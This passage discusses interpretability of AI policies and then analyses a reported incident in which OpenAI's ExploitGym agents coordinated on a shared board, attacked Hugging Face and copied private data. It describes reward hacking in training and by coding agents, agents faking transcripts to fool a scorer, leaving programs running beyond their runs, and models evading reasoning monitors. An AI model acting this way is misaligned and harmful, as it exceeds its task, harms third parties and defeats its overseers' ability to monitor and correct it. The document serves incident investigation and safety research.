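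Kohler and colleagues also tried to predict the interpretability scores of good policies from features of the tasks. The number of inputs was the most important feature, with 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for program size. This suggests that a task can limit how readable a good policy is, whichever class we choose.

The stand-ins leave out a lot, however. A computer multiplies about as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person takes longer to multiply, so running time probably understates how hard formulas are for people. Working out one action of the mountain-car policy takes six multiplications, and following its 114-step run takes 684. Program size can make a program seem harder to read than it is, since changing "v" to "velocity" makes the program longer but easier to read.

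Neither measure tests whether people can predict what a policy will do after reading it. The mountain-car policy does very well on both, yet few readers would notice from its nine numbers that it fails when the car starts at −0.4. A class may also have done badly because the original was copied poorly. On the robots and Atari games, the average copy performed much worse than the original, and better policies of the same class may exist.

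Studies with people would be better evidence. Kohler and colleagues cite several in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and one in which people's ratings of models in the same class varied with size. Rankings by running time agree with these studies, and they count this agreement as support for their method. But networks can rank above trees when measured by program size, and they count this as support too, because Lipton had said compact networks could be easier to read than deep trees. It is hard to see which ranking of trees and networks would have counted against the method.

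### Ranking classes by one question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank whole classes of models without measuring individual ones. They choose a question about a model's decision and work out how quickly the worst-case effort of answering it grows with the model's size. They call one class more interpretable than another with respect to that question if its worst case is easier.

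They illustrate the questions with a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? A rejected author might have to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? The journal might reject any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- How many of the possible inputs with certain features does the model accept? It might accept only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite the journal.

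The following results have been proved for models with yes-or-no inputs. A problem is "easy" if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" if, under standard assumptions, no such method exists.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
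| Number of accepted inputs | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Suppose a bank gives applicants 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for never missing a payment and 1 for having an old account. It approves anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with only the last two has 3 points. To find the smallest change that would get them approved, we add the missing items, starting with the most valuable. A steady job alone is enough, because it raises the score to 7.

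Counting the approved applicants is harder because many combinations reach 5 points. Four facts have only 16 combinations, but 50 facts have about 10¹⁵. In a tree, we can add up the inputs covered by each approving leaf. A leaf that comes after three different tests covers one-eighth of the possible inputs, whatever the rest of the tree looks like.

The smallest set of facts sufficient for a decision tree's output can be hard to find. The path to a leaf always gives a sufficient set, but it may include unnecessary facts. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant is over 30, then approves anyone with a job on both branches. The path for one applicant is "over 30 and has a job", even though having a job is enough for approval. In a large tree, finding the smallest set may require trying a huge number of combinations.

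In these results, neural networks are never easier than the other two classes. Barceló and colleagues also found differences that the table doesn't show. Counting is easy for linear rules if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the bank's case, and approximate counting is easy whatever the weights. Neither is true of neural networks. The researchers proved, again under standard assumptions, that for networks with a certain limit on their weights, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

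These results are good evidence that form makes some difference. But whether trees or linear rules rank higher depends on the question, so the method doesn't produce a single ranking. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their analysis covers only worst cases and explanations of single decisions.

Measuring effort relative to a model's size can also be misleading. In the task with 20 inputs, a method that reads the whole tree once has to visit more than a million leaves, while testing the 20-neuron network on every possible input would take 1,048,576 runs. The tree belongs to the class of models for which counting is easier, but it is so much larger than the network that this hardly helps.

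### Who has to understand it

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make the reader part of the definition. A function is interpretable to a user if two procedures give the same result for every input:

1. Run the function, then translate its output into the user's terms.
2. Translate the input into the user's terms, then let the user work out the answer.

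In their example, a function receives two facts about a picture of a digit: whether the digit is a one and whether it is red. For a zero that isn't red, it receives 0, 0 and returns 1, which translates as "even". The user hears that the digit is neither a one nor red, concludes that it is a zero, and also answers "even". If the user's answer matches the function's translated output only for some inputs, the function is partly interpretable to that user.

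Barbiero and colleagues say that any function is interpretable in principle, because we "only" need a suitable user and translation. But a translation with no limits can perform the computation itself, as the alignment maps did in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. The claim is useful only when we name an actual user and a translation that user can carry out.

Checking the definition directly is impossible for all but the smallest functions. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 100 binary inputs, so a table of every case needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Barbiero and colleagues make the same point, but they wrongly say that the table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Common estimates are around 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a table would need about 266 binary inputs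 to have that many rows.

They propose building models around concepts that people recognise. If ten yes-or-no concepts, such as "round", capture everything in the picture that affects the answer, a table of every combination needs only 1,024 rows. But someone still has to check that the model detects the concepts correctly, and the part that detects them takes all 100 pixels as input. The labels may also be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose concept labelled "one" responds to zeros, and vice versa. If the rest of the model has the same reversal, every answer is right, and a user who checks only the answers won't notice.

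Interpretability also depends on what the user wants to do. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that neither models nor classes of models are intelligible in isolation. This fits Zednik's view that different people need different facts about a system. Even a deep network can therefore be intelligible for some purposes. For example, an engineer can test a face-recognition system with altered images to learn which changes would have prevented a mistake, without knowing how the network works internally.

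Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that a model's complexity sets a limit on its interpretability that neither the choice of language nor the reader's skill can change.

Each side is partly right, because interpretability depends on the reader, but some policies are too complex for any human reader. If a tree with a million leaves follows the odd-number rule, a reader who knows the rule can understand the tree, and one who doesn't probably can't. But if somebody chose the answer at each leaf by tossing a coin, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the tree itself, and expertise wouldn't help.

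### Models written for AI readers

The reader doesn't have to be human. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, tried to produce models that AI agents can understand, because people increasingly use such agents to analyse data. The models predict numbers from tables of data and aren't policies, but the experiment tests simulatability in an unusual way:

1. A coding agent writes a program that fits a model to data and prints a description of it.
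2. A language model reads only the description and answers questions about the fitted model, such as what it would predict for a given input.
3. The coding agent receives the share of correct answers, together with the model's accuracy on 65 data sets, and tries to improve both.

Singh and colleagues used 43 questions in this loop and kept another 157 for the final test. They ranked the models by accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 the best. TabPFN, an existing neural network, ranked 0.16, but the language model answered only 17% of the questions about it correctly. The language model answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression, but the most readable existing models ranked between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, one of the new models, ranked 0.19, and the language model answered 71% of the questions about it correctly.

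Some of the coding agents' other high scores came from cheating. Several models printed descriptions that included the answers to the 43 questions, and did much worse on the questions that Singh and colleagues had held back.

A less obvious problem is that HingeEBM prints a single slope for each input but uses a bent line to make its predictions. Suppose the real prediction stays at 0 until the input reaches 50, then rises by 2 for each unit. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best-fitting straight line is the input minus 25. A reader of that line would expect a prediction of 15 for an input of 40, but the model predicts 0. Eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely had displays optimised separately from the predictor, and some of those displays simplified the predictor in this way.

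The models were still useful. When Singh and colleagues gave them to four AI data-analysis systems, the systems' average scores on 13 data sets rose by 8% to 73%, although a language model did the grading. The readability scores also stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed the language model that read the descriptions.

They didn't test whether people could read the descriptions. There is some reason to expect people's results to differ from a language model's, since explainable boosting machines, which people usually read as graphs, scored only 49% when a language model read them as text. A regulator who relied on an AI reader would need a way to check its answers.

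### Whether a readable policy must perform worse

Zhou and Danks argue that we should almost always expect to lose some performance by restricting ourselves to interpretable models. These models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can't outperform the best model overall, and in practice the subset is usually much smaller than the full set.

The first step is correct, but it allows the best readable model to be as accurate as the best model of any kind. It also compares the best possible models, while a developer gets only the model that training finds. Suppose the best model of any kind would be right 95% of the time and the best readable one 93%. With limited data, training might find an unrestricted model that is right 90% of the time and a readable one that is right 92% of the time. The restriction can help by preventing the model from fitting accidents in its training data.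 Kohler and colleagues suggest that this explains why only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong.

On other tasks, the restriction can remove almost all of the advantage over guessing. On the task with 20 inputs, no tree with at most 1,000 leaves can do noticeably better than a coin toss, because any leaf reached before reading all the inputs covers as many odd cases as even ones. How much accuracy we lose by requiring readability therefore depends on the task and on the limit we choose.

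It also depends on what we count as performance. Lipton thinks people want interpretable models when the score used in training leaves out something they care about. A hiring system should choose productive employees, but it should also be ethical and legal, which is hard to capture in a score. A slightly less accurate model may still be the better choice if people can read it and notice if it breaks the law.

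Readability can create its own problems once a model is in use. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO uses a simple statistical model partly because people can interpret it. But borrowers who know the factors can improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. For example, someone who owes $2,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit can cut the ratio of debt to credit limit from 50% to 25% by getting the limit raised to $8,000.

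Singh and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2018 asked people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees with the model it explains, as HingeEBM's printed slopes do, will sometimes mislead people.

The case for interpretable models requires only that someone can find a readable model that works well enough for the decision in question, not that every decision tree be readable. Kohler and colleagues found such policies for several tasks but not for Seaquest. For high-stakes decisions, it seems reasonable to expect developers to look for a readable policy first and to show their results if they fail.

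### Whether capable agents are too complex to understand

Some people doubt that this search could ever succeed for a very capable agent. One argument relies on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its later state without working through all the steps in between. The Earth's orbit isn't irreducible, since astronomers can calculate where the planet will be far in the future without following it day by day. Ecosystems may well be. The argument continues roughly like this:

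1. A very capable agent and its surroundings form a system as complex as an ecosystem.
2. Systems of this kind are probably irreducible.
3. The quickest way to predict exactly what the agent will do in a new environment is therefore to run it there.
4. Studying its internal parts won't provide a shortcut, and simpler models will give reliable predictions only about a few broad matters.

The first two steps rely on an analogy with biology, and nobody has shown that trained networks are irreducible. A more basic problem is that understanding a rule and predicting its distant results are different things. Take a row of black and white cells in which, at each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these statements is true:

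- Its left neighbour is black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour is black, or both are.

This rule, known as Rule 30, is easy to learn. But if the row starts with a single black cell, the pattern soon becomes so irregular that nobody has found a shortcut for working out the colour of the middle cell after a million steps.

Irreducibility can therefore affect even simple rules that anyone can understand, but it needn't affect every question about a system. For example, we can tell without calculating all 200 steps that the mountain car will stay stuck. Irreducibility is still a good reason to test agents in realistic conditions, since someone who understands each decision may not foresee the result of thousands of them.

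*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a different reply, from physics. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the crystals in its steel vibrate, because these details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. Neural networks may have a similar separation of scales. They may also be modular, with only a few high-level behaviours active at any moment. If deception is one of these behaviours, people might be able to check for it with little effort, without understanding every neuron.

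According to the essay, people are unlikely ever to understand a large network completely, and a network could in principle hide deception too well for anyone to find. But trained networks are a special kind of system, just as the programs people write are a special kind of program. No method can prove what every possible program will do, yet engineers have proved important facts about real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel.

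This is a fair answer to the claim that interpretability is impossible, because one plausible way for it to succeed is enough to cast doubt on that claim. Someone deciding whether to release an agent would need more. The author presents separation of scales as a plausible story rather than a prediction, and is most sympathetic to the worry that very advanced AI will arrive before the methods needed to interpret it.

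Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, proposes a general class of models that agents could use to represent the world. These models can approximate a broad range of random processes and may also be interpretable, which is almost exactly the combination the sceptic says can't exist. Each model is a sparse Bayesian network, in which every variable depends directly on only a few others.

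Following one variable at a time should be easier in such a diagram than in a dense one. But a diagram with a million variables would still be hard to understand as a whole, especially if the variables had no familiar meaning. The agent also uses the model to make plans, so someone who understood every connection would still have to work out what the agent will do.

### Approving a class in advance

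Suppose a regulator wants to let banks use certain loan agents without examining each one. She could approve decision trees with at most 16 leaves, since the class of all decision trees is too broad. Such a tree has at most 15 tests, which a loan officer could read in 75 seconds at five seconds each.

She would still need evidence that officers understand what they read. She could show 30 of them ten unfamiliar trees and ask them to predict decisions about new applicants and find the smallest change that would reverse each decision. If the officers got 95% of the answers right, she could reasonably approve the class for those readers and those two tasks. That result wouldn't show that applicants could understand the trees or that an auditor could use them to find unfair patterns. For an agent that takes many actions in a row, she would also need to ask the officers to predict whole runs.

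A bank could get around the size limit by moving the complexity into an input. A tree with a single test, "Is the risk score above 0.7?", is as simple as a tree can be, but the risk score might come from a neural network with a billion weights. So the regulator would have to restrict the inputs too, for example to facts loan officers can check themselves, such as income and existing debts. She would also have to make sure the tree people read is the program the bank runs.

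## Explaining an AI agent's conduct after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and copied some of its private data.

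Hugging Face's engineers, OpenAI's trainers and a regulator would each want something different explained. The question here is why the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than giving up or submitting whatever they had.

### What the investigators asked and read

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

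- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute?

The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the conduct. According to The Decoder, though, METR wants investigators to ask both what "motives" drove an AI system's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

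The investigators' two main sets of records were the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards its next step. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the moment when an agent wrote each one, which they found for 93 of them.

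No one could read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples of its work. This was risky because GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased research model powered the rest. The investigators say they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. They also couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

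OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. OpenAI had much wider access to the training records, but it was investigating itself.

### Answers or the scorer

The first public explanation was that the agents wanted to steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's data sets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI still gave much the same explanation in August. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

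Their case depends on what the agents already had:

1. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended weakness is useless in 30–40% of the target programs.
2. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. Each could then calculate its own flag without breaking into anything.
3. They had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts. They expected it to fail any agent that got its flag in the wrong way.
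4. They therefore had little use for another copy of the answer. They needed to make the answer they had look legitimate, and for this it would help to know how the scorer worked.

The belief in the third step was false, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Dennett requires a special explanation for a false belief, and the paper provides one. The belief also explains why agents that had the answer kept working for days, which a simple desire for answers doesn't explain.

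The investigators then had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
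| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two motives. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of somebody else's attempt might contain a solution, but might also show how the scorer had marked the attempt. For example, agents downloaded a private archive from a similar test, which fits either motive.

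The four-step argument is better evidence than the 60% figure because it relies on what the agents knew and did, as well as on how a model labelled their reasons. But it doesn't rule out that a large minority were looking for solutions.

### Four explanations of one attack

Even if the agents wanted to understand the scorer, we can still ask why they wanted this so much, what inside the model produced this behaviour, and how hundreds of them came to act together.

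| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves open | How far anyone tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and beliefs | Interest in the scorer, attempts to fake transcripts | Why the agents would go so far | METR compared messages, actions and written reasoning |
| Training | A readiness to cheat and to contact other agents | Why they chose Hugging Face | OpenAI searched past training records |
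| Internal mechanism | Potentially, how the model reached its decisions | Almost everything, until someone proposes one | Neither report describes a test |
| Group organisation | The speed and scale of the attack | Why an agent would join a group at all | METR traced who wrote and read messages |

Explaining the agents' conduct by their goals and beliefs works well until we ask whose success they were pursuing. Some left a small program running to report to the board what the scorer did after they submitted their work. Each risked failing its own task by doing this, and would no longer be running when the information arrived. One agent agreed to end its run early for such an experiment, though it had plenty of working time left.

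That agent had already seen its flag and believed the scorer would fail it anyway. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its agreement looks like a desire to help the group, but an agent that cared only about its own score would also have had little to lose by agreeing, though nothing to gain. The agent that first thought of these programs removed its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. As with the toy car, more than one set of goals fits much of the behaviour.

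OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a website that didn't let it set the time. It gave itself control of the computer, changed the time and also received a reward. OpenAI reports that cheating of this general kind became more common over the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of improvised communication between agents, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply, although improvised communication didn't become much more common overall.

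OpenAI's version of the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This doesn't show that agents used the board only because their tasks were impossible, since agents with hard tasks also tend to work for longer. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part. It set these allowances itself, so this finding is closer to an experimental result, provided that it didn't give larger allowances to agents with harder tasks.

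All of this makes the attack less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the agents chose Hugging Face. Agents trained this way might equally have spent the week attacking OpenAI's own systems, as some did.

**Internal mechanism.** A mechanistic explanation might identify a pattern of activity that represents the scorer's supposed check and show that the model's decision to join the attack depends on it. Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention, replacing that activity with activity from a run in which the agent knew there was no check. OpenAI kept the research model in restricted storage, so the test is still possible, but until someone runs it, a mechanistic explanation of the attack remains hypothetical.

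**Group organisation.** About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. The news and assignments that spread across the board can explain this sudden rise. Neither the agents' training nor their tasks can explain it alone, because neither had changed that morning.

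The end of the attack is less informative. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the main organisers, and activity fell. We would expect this if the organisers mattered, but the attack also had fewer participants by then, and they had found little that would help them trick the scorer.

These explanations mostly fit together. Training could have made the agents ready to cheat, the impossible tasks gave them a reason to, a false belief led them to the scorer, and the board turned separate attempts into one attack. The disagreement is about how much each contributed, which matters for deciding what to fix first.

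### The model and the system around it

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To make an agent, developers put it inside a larger system. A program called a harness runs the model repeatedly, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. The system also includes the instructions, any stored notes, the limits on what the tools can reach, and sometimes other agents. A **model explanation** covers why the model responds to a given text as it does. A **system explanation** also covers how that text reached the model and what happened to its response.

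After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from one of OpenAI's products instead of the simpler ones OpenAI uses for research. An explanation that mentioned only the model's training would leave out the effect of the harness and instructions.

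The experiment doesn't show what caused the fall, though, because OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together. Its report also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would need to test each harness, old and new, with each set of instructions. They would also need to check that the model still solves the tasks it can, since a model that gives up early would also attack fewer computers.

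An agent's memory can also be stored outside the model. The computers that the agents worked on sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased what it had done since, but messages on the board survived. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. Someone who examined only that agent's transcript after the reset would find no record of why it had started the work, because the reason was on the board.

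### From one agent to hundreds

Most of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, but explaining one of them may not explain the others, because identical models can act differently when their tasks, remaining time and messages differ. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out. Another held back from a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's computers but carried on using stolen access. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private data set. A fourth vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the third obeyed.

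If we chose one agent at random from the busiest hour, there would be about a 40% chance that the scorer wasn't its main motive, even if all the labels were right. Its transcript could be clear and still mislead us about most of the agents.

Studying more agents helps less than we might expect, because they read one another's messages. Suppose one agent writes that Hugging Face may have information about the scorer, and 96 others read this and repeat it in their reasoning. We would count 97 agents with the same motive, but they didn't arrive at it independently. We would learn more by checking whether agents that hadn't read the message formed the same plan.

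A group can also do things that don't appear in any one agent's plan. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet, others tried them and copied its later discoveries, and another eventually organised the work. Across the whole board, one coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that led back to it. But this agent wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face, so explaining its goals wouldn't explain the attack.

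Treating the group as a single agent would be the opposite mistake. Agents ignored requests to wait, overwrote one another's files and sometimes confused each other's names. One proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. "The group wanted to understand the scorer" usefully summarizes where most of its effort went, but it is little help in predicting what any particular agent would do next.

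### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Much of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning, which was often surprisingly frank. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is fairly good evidence that an agent recognised the limits of its task, since an agent making excuses would be unlikely to admit that it was exceeding them.

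In one respect, the reasoning was more reliable than the record of actions. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and the investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases they found were all small tests. A search for agents trying to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. For some reason, the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

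A model's stated reasoning can look honest but be unfaithful, leaving out what most influenced its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a detail that changes the model's answer to a question, then checking whether its reasoning mentions that detail.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned them. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained a model in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong, hinted answer. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

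These results should make us cautious about assuming that an agent lacks an aim because it doesn't mention it. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from humans. Suppose we initially thought an agent had a 20% chance of having this aim, and that agents with the aim mention it only a quarter of the time. After reading a transcript that didn't mention it, we should lower the chance only to about 16%. This case differs from the hint experiments, though. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but an agent that plans an attack over several days has to write down much of the plan to keep track of it, so it has many more chances to reveal an aim.

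A second problem is that a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents' motives look better than they were.

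Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's statement that the model showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. This means that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found the decrease in its standard tests, in which nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

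It also ran tests in which it told Astra to evade the programs that monitor its reasoning, and OpenAI concluded that models of this class could do so. Forkast reported that one measure of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better than another and still be harder to investigate when it does misbehave.

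Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which the model can process information repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all.

This doesn't discredit the July transcripts, because Astra wasn't one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. But if a model like Astra were involved in a similar incident, investigators would probably learn less from reading its transcripts and have to rely more on experiments.

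### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The investigators worked from records after the attack, so they couldn't write down each explanation's predictions beforehand. Researchers could still record predictions before new runs of the test, using a sealed copy of its environment with an imitation of Hugging Face.

| Change to the test | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Tell agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag | If they submit their flags and stop, the false belief was driving them. If they keep attacking other computers, a habit from training is more likely. |
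| Make the scorer's code and a set of solutions equally easy to reach | The choice agents make first would help separate the two main motives. |
| Give agents the same time but no way to contact one another | If attacks almost disappear, the group matters more than each agent's own goals. |
| Replace the impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones | If agents still cheat as often, impossibility wasn't the main cause. |
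| Compare versions of the model saved before and after cheating rose in training | If only the later version attacks, training during that period probably contributed. |

The first change seems the most useful, since it is easy to make and the explanations lead to different predictions about its effect. However, researchers would have to check that the agents believed what they were told, because an agent that had read the paper might think the statement was a trick.

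Researchers could also restart an agent from the point in its transcript just before it joined the attack. They could run it 100 times with the original messages and 100 times without the ones that mention other agents taking part. If it joined 90 times with those messages and 30 times without them, the messages made a large difference, whatever the agent wrote about its reasons. The same method could test whether an assignment mattered. Researchers would learn much less about the group this way, because the other agents' replies would stay fixed.

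Most of these experiments need the research model that drove the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but results from it might not apply to the research model, because OpenAI had trained that model to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped running the research model and the models derived from it, and its own researchers could no longer access the research model. This was a sensible way to prevent another attack, but it means only OpenAI can decide whether anyone runs the tests.
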